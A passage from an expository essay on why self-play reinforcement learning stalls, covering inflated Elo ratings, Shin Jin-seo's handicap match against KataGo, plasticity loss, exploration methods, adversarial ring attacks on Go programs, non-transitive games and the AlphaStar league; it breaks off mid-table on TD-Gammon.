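Wu suggested studying smaller boards, where programs can get closer to perfection. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* describes a 2026 collection of millions of analysed positions on the 9×9 board. The new version holds about 70% more data than the previous one. Most of the openings rated as draws in the old version are still rated as draws, and the extra analysis overturned no major line, although some positions deep in the side lines changed from winning to losing. This stability suggests that the main lines are close to perfect play, but it doesn't prove it, because KataGo produced both versions and could have repeated its mistakes.

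### Ratings that rise without better play

Leela Zero's rating of 16,000 may be misleading. As moha pointed out in the 2020 thread, a self-play rating can keep climbing long after a program has stopped improving.

Suppose that each new version of a program scores 60% against the one before. Each step adds 70 Elo, so twenty steps add 1,400, which predicts that the newest version will beat the first in all but about 3 games in 10,000. But each version may have improved partly by learning to exploit weaknesses specific to its predecessor, and those gains may not help at all against other opponents. If so, the total overstates how much the program has improved.

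Luck can inflate ratings too. If a new version replaces the old one whenever it scores at least 55% in a 400-game match without draws, a version that is only as strong as the old one will pass about one time in forty. If the rating counts the match score as a real gain, each lucky pass adds at least 35 Elo. With enough new versions, the rating will rise even if the program plays no better.

KataGo's two networks show that a self-play rating is a poor measure of how far a program is from perfect play. Husna and Müller list the strong network at 13,489 Elo and the weak one at 7,098. Taken literally, that gap means the weak network would score about one point in ten thousand trillion games. On the 22 adapted puzzles, with a small search, the strong network averaged 17 correct moves and the weak one 9. Despite its rating advantage of more than 6,000 Elo, the strong network still got about a quarter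 of the puzzles wrong.

The remedy is to add older versions and unrelated opponents to the rating pool, or a perfect player where one exists, as Jones did for Hex. The most independent opponents available for the strongest Go programs are people, who now need a handicap.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. He placed two black stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point in compensation. In Lantz's interview *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse values this head start at about 18.5 points.

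IT之家 (IT Home) reports in *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) that Shin had five hours per game, plus one 30-second overtime period, and that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards and had to move within 20 seconds.

| Game | Result | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | KataGo won by resignation after 245 moves | Shin's position began to slip after move 70, and KataGo was ahead by move 102 |
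| 2 | Shin won by 4.5 points after 290 moves | He steered the opening into a long known sequence that filled almost a quarter of the board |
| 3 | Shin won by 11.5 points | He avoided large fights and protected his territory |

KataGo had 20 seconds a move, or at most about 48 minutes for its 145 moves in the second game, and could not think during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match, describes Shin's extra time as part of the handicap, meant to give the two sides roughly equal chances.

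Morse doesn't believe that Shin could have kept an even game close, although his own calculation from the third game suggests it. Shin started 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so he lost only 7 points of his lead, and fair compensation for moving second is about 7.5 points. Morse thinks that KataGo played too cautiously because the organisers had toned down its handicap mode, in which it plays more aggressively to draw a weaker opponent into mistakes.

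Three games are also a small sample. Morse says that FineArt, another strong Go program, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals. If Shin had a 10% chance of winning each game, he would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time; with a 30% chance, he would do so about 22% of the time. The result is decent evidence that Shin did better under these conditions than a typical professional does against FineArt, but it does not show that he was the favourite.

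The match is even weaker evidence of how far KataGo is from perfect play. A perfect player that starts 18 points behind can guarantee only that it loses by no more than 18. To win, it needs its opponent to make mistakes, and the best way to provoke them may differ from the best play against a perfect opponent. Still, a program that provoked more of Shin's mistakes would have won more games, so KataGo probably has room to improve at handicap Go. According to Morse, the sponsors plan another match next year and may restore KataGo's handicap mode and let it think during its opponent's turns. If the same network then wins, changes in settings and thinking time will have been enough to reverse the result.

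## When the network loses the ability to learn

A network that learns to recognise pictures trains on the same pictures with the same labels from start to finish. In reinforcement learning, the network's progress changes its training data. For example, once a program survives the first level of a video game, it starts to collect experience from the second.

Its targets often change too. Many algorithms use the rule from the noughts-and-crosses table, which moves each position's value towards the value of the next. Suppose a move earns no reward and leads to a position with an estimated value of 10. If the algorithm discounts future value by 1%, the target for that move is 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. If the estimate later rises to 14, the target becomes 13.86, although nothing in the game has changed. A table can change one value at a time, but a network's estimates all share the same weights, so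 correcting one shifts many others, including some used to calculate targets.

Under these conditions a network can gradually get worse at learning from new data, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned, as the largest Oware network did with openings.

### Collapse on an unchanged task

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk forwards using PPO, a standard algorithm. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps, then collapsed as training continued. After 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode, although neither its body nor the floor had changed. A modified version of the algorithm kept improving for all 50 million steps, so the task allowed better performance than standard PPO had reached.

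A robot that keeps falling over also collects poor experience, so it is hard to tell whether its failures come from bad learning or bad data. A separate test avoided this problem by using photographs. A network learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs of similar average difficulty. It labelled up to 88% of test pictures correctly on the early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair it did little or no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

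### Units that stop responding

A typical unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If a unit outputs zero for every input, no training signal passes through it, so its incoming weights stop changing and it usually keeps outputting zero.

In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) score each unit by dividing its average activity by the average for its layer. If four units have average outputs of 4.8, 2.2, 0.96 and 0.04, the layer's average is 2 and the scores are 2.4, 1.1, 0.48 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.025, the last unit counts as dormant. When the researchers trained DQN, a well-known algorithm for Atari video games, the share of dormant units rose throughout training.

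The researchers then looked for what makes units dormant. In a picture-labelling network, the number of dormant units fell over time if the labels stayed fixed, but jumped whenever the researchers shuffled the labels. In a game-playing network that learned from a fixed recording of past games, dormant units still accumulated, so changing data could not be the main cause. When the researchers fixed the targets as well, the number fell. This is good evidence that changing targets cause most of the dormancy.

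Removing the dormant units did not affect how well the program played, because it was not using them. The harm appeared when the network had to learn something new. When the researchers trained a network with many dormant units to copy a stronger player, its performance got worse as training went on, while a freshly initialised network kept improving.

Their remedy, ReDo, checks for dormant units at regular intervals. It gives each one new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes at first but the unit can learn again. ReDo helped most when the program made many weight updates for each step of experience, a setting in which ordinary DQN collapsed. Making the layers two or four times as wide helped only slightly, and the standard-width network with ReDo did much better, so at least in these games the problem was unused units rather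 than too few units.

### Growing weights and lost variety

Dohare and colleagues found other changes besides dormant units in networks that had lost plasticity. One was that the average absolute value of the weights had grown. Large weights can slow learning because a step size that suits one weight may be far too large or too small for another. A common remedy is to penalize large weights, as the c‖θ‖² term does in AlphaGo Zero's loss. In the robot experiment this penalty made the collapse less severe, but it also kept the weights so small that the program could not commit to good behaviour.

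The units in a layer also became more alike. To measure this, the researchers split a layer's output into independent patterns and calculated each pattern's share *p* of the total. The *effective rank* is then

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p* log *p*)

Four patterns with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, it is only about 1.2, so a single unit could compute most of what the layer computes.

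These measures don't fully explain plasticity loss. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made plasticity loss worse in a test on handwritten digits, but all three measures were about the same as without dropout.

Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called *continual backpropagation*, which adds a small replacement step to ordinary training. The program scores each unit by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The program keeps a running average of this score and occasionally replaces the unit with the lowest average. As in ReDo, the new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Because its score starts at zero, the program protects it from replacement for a set number of updates.

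Continual backpropagation rarely replaces units. In one experiment the rate was 0.00001 per unit per update, so in a layer of 512 units it replaced about one every 200 updates. That experiment trained a network on five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. An ordinary network ended up 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch on all the classes, and continual backpropagation prevented this loss of accuracy entirely. It also kept the robot improving for 50 million steps, although there it needed a slight weight penalty as well, because without one the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

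Dohare and colleagues conclude that only methods that keep adding variety can maintain plasticity indefinitely. That seems too strong given their own results. With the photographs, a weight penalty alone kept performance improving for at least 5,000 pairs.

### Overfitting to early experience

A network can also fit its first experiences so closely that it fails to learn from better ones. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers let the program collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on those points alone, and then resumed normal training. The program had still not recovered after almost a million new data points.

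Another experiment used nine updates per step, which is closer to how programs are trained in practice. The program performed poorly, but a new network with the same design, trained on the program's stored experience, quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing program had collected enough good data but could not learn from it. Training a fresh network on a program's old data and checking whether it does better is also a practical way to measure the problem.

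The remedy is to reset the last few layers of the network, or sometimes the whole network, to random values at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers quickly. Nikishin and colleagues added resets to three existing algorithms.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Score without resets | Score with resets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 | 26% |
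| SAC | Simulated robots, from direct measurements | 501 | 656 | 31% |
| DrQ | Simulated robots, from images | 569 | 762 | 34% |

The uncertainty ranges for SAC overlap, but those for SPR and DrQ do not. With 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's score.

It is less clear that overfitting was the cause. Sokar and colleagues studied the same collapse at high numbers of updates and linked it to dormant units. A reset removes both the overfitting and the dormant units, so its success doesn't show which of them caused the collapse. In their comparison on 17 Atari games, ReDo did better than resetting one layer, which suggests that dormant units cause at least part of the problem.

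### Value estimates trained on other estimates

When each value estimate serves as a target for another, an error can grow. If the program overestimates one position, it will overestimate the positions that lead to it. Because the same weights produce all the estimates, raising those may raise the first one again. Researchers can detect this by comparing the predicted values with the rewards that follow.

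Nikishin and colleagues saw errors of this kind in both directions. In one task, the estimates grew far too large and were still abnormal after hundreds of thousands of updates. In another, where the program had to swing up a pole and rewards were rare, the estimates collapsed to a useless solution. The program reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but learned nothing from those successes. Resets led to near-optimal behaviour in both tasks.

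Unstable value estimates can matter more than gradual loss of plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and the benefit grew as the program's observations became noisier. In the most difficult settings, however, unstable value estimates became the main cause of failure. Resets also worked better alone than with layer normalisation, a common way to stabilise a network, so combining remedies does not always help.

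AlphaZero largely avoids this feedback because its value target is the actual result of the game. Its targets still change, since the results and the search's choices change as the players improve. Neumann and Gros suggest, only as a hypothesis, that these changing targets could have harmed the large Oware networks by making units dormant.

### Why deeper networks failed, and what fixed them

For years, most reinforcement-learning networks had only two to five layers, because deeper ones often did worse. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the training signal, which weakens as it travels backwards from the output through every layer. If each layer passes on 80% of the signal, only about 1% is left after 20 layers. Depth was harmful only when the training targets kept changing. Deep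 networks learned to label pictures well while the labels stayed fixed, but their performance collapsed when the researchers kept shuffling the labels.

The researchers added direct connections from the early layers to all the later ones and changed the optimiser, which turns the training signal into weight changes. The new version beat the old one in 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median improvement of 83%. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) also treats a weakening training signal as a cause of plasticity loss and proposes a remedy that people can add to existing algorithms.

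Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used much deeper networks. Their simulated robots had to reach a given goal, and the networks learned by solving a classification problem, picking which of several states came later in the same attempt. The recorded attempt contains the answer, so the network does not have to train on its own value estimates. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied scores by 2 to 5 in robot-arm tasks and by more than 50 in some humanoid tasks.

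The improvement often came in jumps. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal; with 16, it walked upright. With 256, it learned to vault over a wall in a maze. Performance in that maze was still improving at 1,024 layers, when the researchers ran out of computing power.

The conventional algorithms that Wang and colleagues tested, which train value estimates on other estimates, did not improve with depth beyond 4 layers, and some got worse. Anyone who had tested depth only with those algorithms would have concluded that it was useless. A person or program that changes one part of a design at a time can miss a large improvement for the same reason.

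A larger network may also only postpone the loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models to predict text while cycling repeatedly through eight languages. After each cycle they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The models with 5 million and 12 million weights learned more slowly after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million did so only after the seventh. Even the largest, with 314 million, eventually got worse, and the delay grew more slowly than the size of the model. Plasticity loss also occurred when the mix of languages stayed constant, so it does not require sudden changes in the data. The result suggests that size alone is not a lasting remedy, although these models were small by current standards and did not use reinforcement learning.

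### When the plateau is only a setting

Sometimes a network can still learn but stops improving because its learning rate is too high, so each update moves the weights too far. Kochenbauer (2019) explains in *What is an LR drop?*, a post on a Leela Chess Zero forum, that large adjustments suit the random weights at the start of training but later make the weights overshoot their best values. If the best value of a weight is 1.00 and each update moves it by about 0.10, it will keep jumping around that value. Lowering the learning rate makes the updates smaller, which lets the weight settle closer to 1.00.

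KataGo's third major run, which ended in June 2020, had an unusually clear plateau of this kind. KataGo's training history lists these Elo ratings for networks of three depths:

| Day of training | Learning rate | 20 blocks | 30 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Before the final cuts | 1,529 | 1,643 | 1,687 |
| 145.5 | Before the final cuts | 1,539 | 1,648 | 1,690 |
| 150 | Divided by 3.5 (by 2 for 20 blocks) | 1,577 | 1,759 | 1,788 |
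| 157 | Divided by 2 again | 1,645 | 1,908 | 1,919 |

The 40-block network gained 3 rating points in four weeks and then 229 in less than two, although neither its design nor the game had changed. With a lead of 229, the later version would be expected to score 79 points from 100 games against the earlier one.

The jump is less clear-cut than it looks. From day 117 the developers were also experimenting with outside data, and some of those experiments did not help, which may have caused part of the plateau. The ratings also come mainly from games within the same run, which can inflate them. Still, the developers attribute the large gains to the lower learning rate.

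But a low learning rate also slows later learning. Leela Chess Zero's *Test10 learning rate has been lowered* (2018) announced a final cut to "squeeze some more Elo out of it" and a plan to then start a new run from scratch. KataGo's current public run, which began in November 2020, has instead kept its rate high, probably so that the network can keep learning.

That choice keeps the official networks weaker at any given moment than they could be. When KataGo's developers released the first official network with a new architecture in March 2023, they warned that its "far higher" learning rate might make it weaker than an earlier network of the same type, which KataGo's *Releases* page describes as a one-off trained for a 2022 tournament. Some competitive users later trained their own version, FD3, at much lower rates. In April 2025, KataGo's *Extra Networks* page described it as "probably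 similar in strength or slightly stronger" than the official networks in normal games. This judgement is informal, but it fits the pattern of 2020. The official rating curve therefore shows the strength of a network that is still taking large steps, and lowering the rate on a copy could produce a stronger player at any point in the run.

### Who has to apply the remedy

These cases support the part of the claim about redesign. The walking robot's program did not recover with more training, and the deep networks needed new connections or a different algorithm. People diagnosed each problem and invented each remedy, often after researchers had accepted the limit as normal for years.

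But engineers did not have to return at every plateau. Once someone has added ReDo or continual backpropagation to the inner loop, the program finds and replaces weak units during ordinary training. Resets can also run in the inner loop, on a timer. Cutting the learning rate is even simpler to automate, since a program could lower it whenever the rating had stopped rising for a week. People still choose the thresholds and intervals, but Nikishin and colleagues suggest that a program could learn when to reset. Automatic tuning could choose many of the other settings.

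A network that can learn also needs useful data. Wang and colleagues tested this by having one network collect all the data while a deep network and a shallow one learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but a shallow collector explored too little, and both learners did badly.

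## When self-generated experience stops teaching

A reinforcement-learning program learns only from the situations it encounters. If its own play never leads to a reward, or never reaches the positions the program misjudges, more play of the same kind won't help, even if the network can still learn. The resulting plateau is a limit of the training design, because the program would improve again with a different source of experience.

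### Rewards that random play never reaches

At the start of training, a program acts more or less at random, and it learns little until an action earns a reward. Random actions seldom earn one in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects keys. As a simplified example, suppose the first reward takes 20 correct choices in a row and a random choice is correct one time in four. The program would need about 4²⁰, or a trillion, attempts to find it.

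One remedy gives the program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that methods with this bonus did better than those without it but still struggled with Montezuma's Revenge and with Pitfall, another Atari game. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes these struggles to two faults. The program can lose track of a promising area before it has finished exploring it. It also keeps trying random actions on the way back to a distant place, so it often fails to get there.

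Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places the program has reached and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a place from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with better routes to old ones.

In the simplified example, a program that could save its place after ten correct choices would need about a million attempts for each half, or about two million in total instead of a trillion. The real reduction would be smaller, because the program would also make attempts from saved places that lead nowhere.

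| Average score | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, places told apart by a shrunken screen image | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, places told apart by features people chose | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

The last two rows differ mainly in what counts as a new place. A game has far too many states to save them all, so Go-Explore groups similar ones into cells. The general version shrinks the screen image until similar scenes look the same, and uses a formula the researchers wrote to tune the shrinking. In the other version, the researchers defined cells by the room number and the character's coordinates, plus the level and the keys in Montezuma's Revenge. The score in that game rose about fortyfold, partly because coordinates also allowed a better rule for picking cells. It passed the human record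 of 1.2 million, and only the test's time limit kept it from going higher. Without that limit, one agent often scored over 40 million.

Go-Explore also relied on returning to a saved place by restoring the game simulator to that exact state, which isn't possible in the real world. The routes it found this way were brittle, so a second stage trained a network to follow them while the researchers added randomness to the game. They also built a variant that returns to saved places by playing the game.

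A simulated robot arm provided a cleaner test of the method. The arm earned a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. In a billion frames, PPO, the standard algorithm whose performance collapsed on the walking robot, never earned that reward, and neither did a bonus method that used the same human-chosen cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found successful routes with a fiftieth of that experience, and the networks trained on those routes succeeded in 99% of trials. The cells therefore weren't enough on their own; the program also had to return to them reliably.

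### Positions that both players avoid

Every board game ends in a result, so rewards are never rare in self-play. Exploration can still fail because both players are the same program. If the program wrongly rates a move as bad, both sides avoid it, so the program rarely sees the games that would correct the mistake.

David Wu tried to fill one such gap in KataGo, as he describes on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is often considered the hardest Go problem. Some early choices have effects 100 moves later, and the shapes on the board are very unusual. People have published books about it without settling the answer. Go programs missed many of the key moves. One of these programs was a version of KataGo that had just finished a 19-day training run and matched ELF OpenGo, Facebook's superhuman program.

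Wu trained the same network for one more week on the same 28 graphics processors, but started about 70% of its games from positions in the problem. Roughly a sixth of those games began at the problem's opening position. The rest began at positions taken from human solution attempts and from KataGo's preferred lines. Wu did not tell the program which moves people thought best. He adjusted the compensation points to make each game even by KataGo's estimate, so losing a single point could lose the game.

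By the end of the week, KataGo had found most of the surprising moves that people had discovered, including a very strange one that appeared only in the last few days. It also suggested new moves. The best human line has Black winning by 3 points, while KataGo's has White winning by 1 or 2. Early human analysis supported the new moves but was not conclusive, and KataGo still misjudged some side lines.

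This was a single informal run with no comparison, and Wu also changed some training details, such as giving more weight to positions the network had predicted poorly. But the network was the same size and used the same basic algorithm, so the earlier failure probably came from a lack of relevant experience. A person had to notice the gap and supply the positions. Wu leaves open whether KataGo would have succeeded from the problem's opening position alone, without the human lines.

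KataGo's developers used a similar approach for the 9×9 board. *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes several months of extra training on three graphics processors. The training games started from positions in human and computer games, blind spots that people had identified, and openings and handicap patterns that people had specified by hand. In some fast tests, the new network rated as much as 200 Elo above KataGo's main networks.

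Those tests used varied forced openings, and the developers warn that the gap depends on the openings and the amount of search. Specialising probably helped too, since this network no longer had to play well on the full board and got worse at it. The gain is therefore weaker evidence about starting positions than the *Igo Hatsuyoron* run. Still, the main run had not made the special networks unnecessary by 2026, when the release notes in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* continued to direct 9×9 players to them.

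### An attacker that loses to amateurs

Wu knew where to look for KataGo's weakness, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to find weaknesses by itself. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

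The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, using only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

Researchers trained a new attacker against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a deeper flaw. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

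| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 positions | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million positions | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million positions | 72% | 50 |

Search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. KataGo is already much stronger than any person when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

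The attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones. The attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained against either, so separate self-play runs had left similar weaknesses.

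### Defences that new attacks got past

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo when it searched only 32 positions per move. But after more training against the improved network, the attacker won 47% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions.

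Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. One defence used nine rounds of training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender.

The other defence changed the network. Like most Go programs, KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

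| Defence | New attack | Defender's search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Another ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
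| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the first attack in the table won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when its opponent searched 512 positions, but just 4% when it searched 4,096. Most of the successful new attacks still used rings, though, and in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer doubted that the differences between the variants meant much. A person could defend against all of them in much the same way, but training the programs against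 one variant did not protect them against the next.

The vision transformer is the most informative case because it had learned only from its own games. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it with no further training. So convolution does not explain the flaw, although Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might avoid it. They consider self-play a likely cause. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, it won't defend the ring when playing one side or attack it when playing the other.

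The transformer also reproduced a second known weakness. The project's page *Vision transformer* reports that the program won two of its three games against professionals. It played Ryan Li twice and lost the first game after misplaying the "flying dagger", a complicated corner pattern that had troubled earlier programs. KataGo's developers had corrected this weakness with hand-made positions, which the transformer never saw. Li agreed to avoid the pattern in the rematch, and the program won.

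These results show that a program can play far above human level on average and still make errors that years of ordinary self-play did not remove. The errors hardly affect its rating, since normal opponents don't build such rings. It is less clear whether people have to find them. People wrote the ring positions for KataGo, but a program found the ring attack, and the nine rounds needed no hand-made positions. Compute was a large obstacle because the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think that more varied attacks that need less compute might eventually produce a robust program.

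### When beating the last version is not progress

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the ring attacker, and the ring attacker beats KataGo. A game with loops like this is *non-transitive*, and self-play in such a game can keep returning to earlier strategies instead of improving.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. Suppose the better choice wins only 75% of the time because of luck, and each new version of a program learns the best reply to the previous version.

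| Version | Choice | Score against the previous version | Rating if the gains add up | Predicted score against version 1 | Actual score against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | Paper | 75% | 191 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | Scissors | 75% | 382 | 90% | 25% |
| 4 | Rock | 75% | 573 | 96% | 50% |

Each version passes its test, and the rating climbs by 191 Elo every time. But version 4 is version 1 again.

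In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved that any two-player game of this general kind splits into a transitive part, which ratings describe, and a cyclic part, which they can't. For example, among three players, A might have an advantage of 3 over B, and B an advantage of 3 over C, while A and C are even. If each player's rating is its average advantage against all three players, including itself, then A is rated 1, B is rated 0 and C is rated −1.

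| Pair | Actual advantage | Difference in rating | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C over A | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The last column is purely cyclic, like rock-paper-scissors, with each player leading the next by 2. Self-play works well when the transitive part dominates, because a player that beats the latest version then usually beats the older ones too.

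One remedy is to train against a mixture of all past versions, a method called *fictitious self-play*. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to a history of one rock and one paper is paper. As paper becomes more common in the history, the best reply changes to scissors, and later to rock. Over time, the history approaches equal shares of all three choices, a mixture that no opponent can exploit.

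Balduzzi and colleagues also trained whole populations, in which each useful player practises against the opponents it already beats or ties. Players don't practise against opponents that beat them, because training rock to beat paper would make it more like scissors, and the population would lose variety. The researchers tested the method on two games about dividing limited resources, where loops are common. It beat the alternatives, and ordinary self-play did worst. Part of that gap arose because they entered only self-play's final player. When they kept all its past players, self-play still came last in one game but slightly beat two of the population methods in the other.

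How much this matters for Go depends on where the loops are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the games people enjoy have many loops at middling skill and few at high skill, like a spinning top that is wide in the middle and narrow at its tip. The paper also proves that Go contains a loop of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each player signals its strategy by placing stones on its own half of the board, and the two then play out the result that a fixed table assigns to that pair of strategies. Nobody plays Go like this, so we can't learn much about strong players from the proof.

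The evidence for the narrow tip comes from experiments on small games, including Go on a 3×3 board, with about 1,000 sampled players for each game. Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest player in a population with one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies, while populations above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest ones. A program that starts higher up the spinning top, for example because it uses search, should need less variety. This may be why plain self-play worked so well for AlphaZero.

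Wang and colleagues present the ring attacker as evidence against a narrow tip, since KataGo is near the top and still belongs to a loop. This conflicts only partly with the spinning-top idea, because the looser version requires only a comparison between groups of players at different levels, which a weak player like the attacker would hardly affect. But the loop does show that a program that beats strong opponents can still lose to weak ones.

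### The AlphaStar league

Loops are a practical problem in StarCraft II, a video game of real-time battles between armies, because each type of army is strong against some types and weak against others. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong players. DeepMind therefore designed a league in which some programs train only to expose the faults of others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes three roles.

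| Role | Number | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Themselves and past players from the whole league, especially those that beat them |
| Main exploiters | 3 | The current main agents |
| League exploiters | 6 | Past players from the whole league |

The exploiters don't need to be good all-round players. The training procedure periodically resets them to their starting point, which makes them more likely to find new weaknesses. The main agents then train against the exploiters and learn to correct those weaknesses, which gives them some of the experience that KataGo's self-play lacked.

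In a smaller version of the experiment, with one map and one type of match-up, main agents alone reached 1,540 Elo. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Ordinary self-play reached 1,519, but the small Elo gap between it and main agents alone barely reflected a large difference in how they did against their own past versions. The lowest win rate averaged only 46% for self-play, compared with about 70% for the main agents, which trained against a mixture of opponents.

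The league did not solve the exploration problem. To benefit from aircraft, for instance, a program has to build them and use them well over thousands of steps, and its clumsy first attempts make it lose more often. The researchers therefore trained every agent to imitate human games first, then rewarded it for following human strategies or nudged it towards them during reinforcement learning. Without any human data, the program in the smaller experiment reached only 149 Elo, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" opponent.

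People designed the league's roles and supplied the human games, but the league ran automatically for 44 days and created almost 900 players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not measure how well AlphaStar would perform against someone who played it repeatedly.

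## What human redesign added to game programs

The second part of the claim is that only a change of design gets a stalled program improving again. A few game programs have public records long enough to test this. Their play improved for years, but developers often trained them longer, added compute and changed the design at the same time. The most useful evidence therefore comes from the steps where developers changed only one of these.

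### TD-Gammon, version by version

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by self-play. It updated its estimates after each turn, much like the value table for noughts and crosses.

Tesauro's first backgammon networks received only the number of pieces at each place on the board. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that they learned basic tactics, such as hitting an exposed enemy piece, within a few thousand games, and subtler ideas after tens of thousands. The best network had 40 hidden units (the units between its input and output) and trained for 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games.

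Neurogammon's input also included hand-made features, extra numbers that encode expert concepts such as the strength of a blockade. Tesauro added these features to TD-Gammon to produce version 1.0.

| Version | Hidden units | Self-play games | Search depth in turns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
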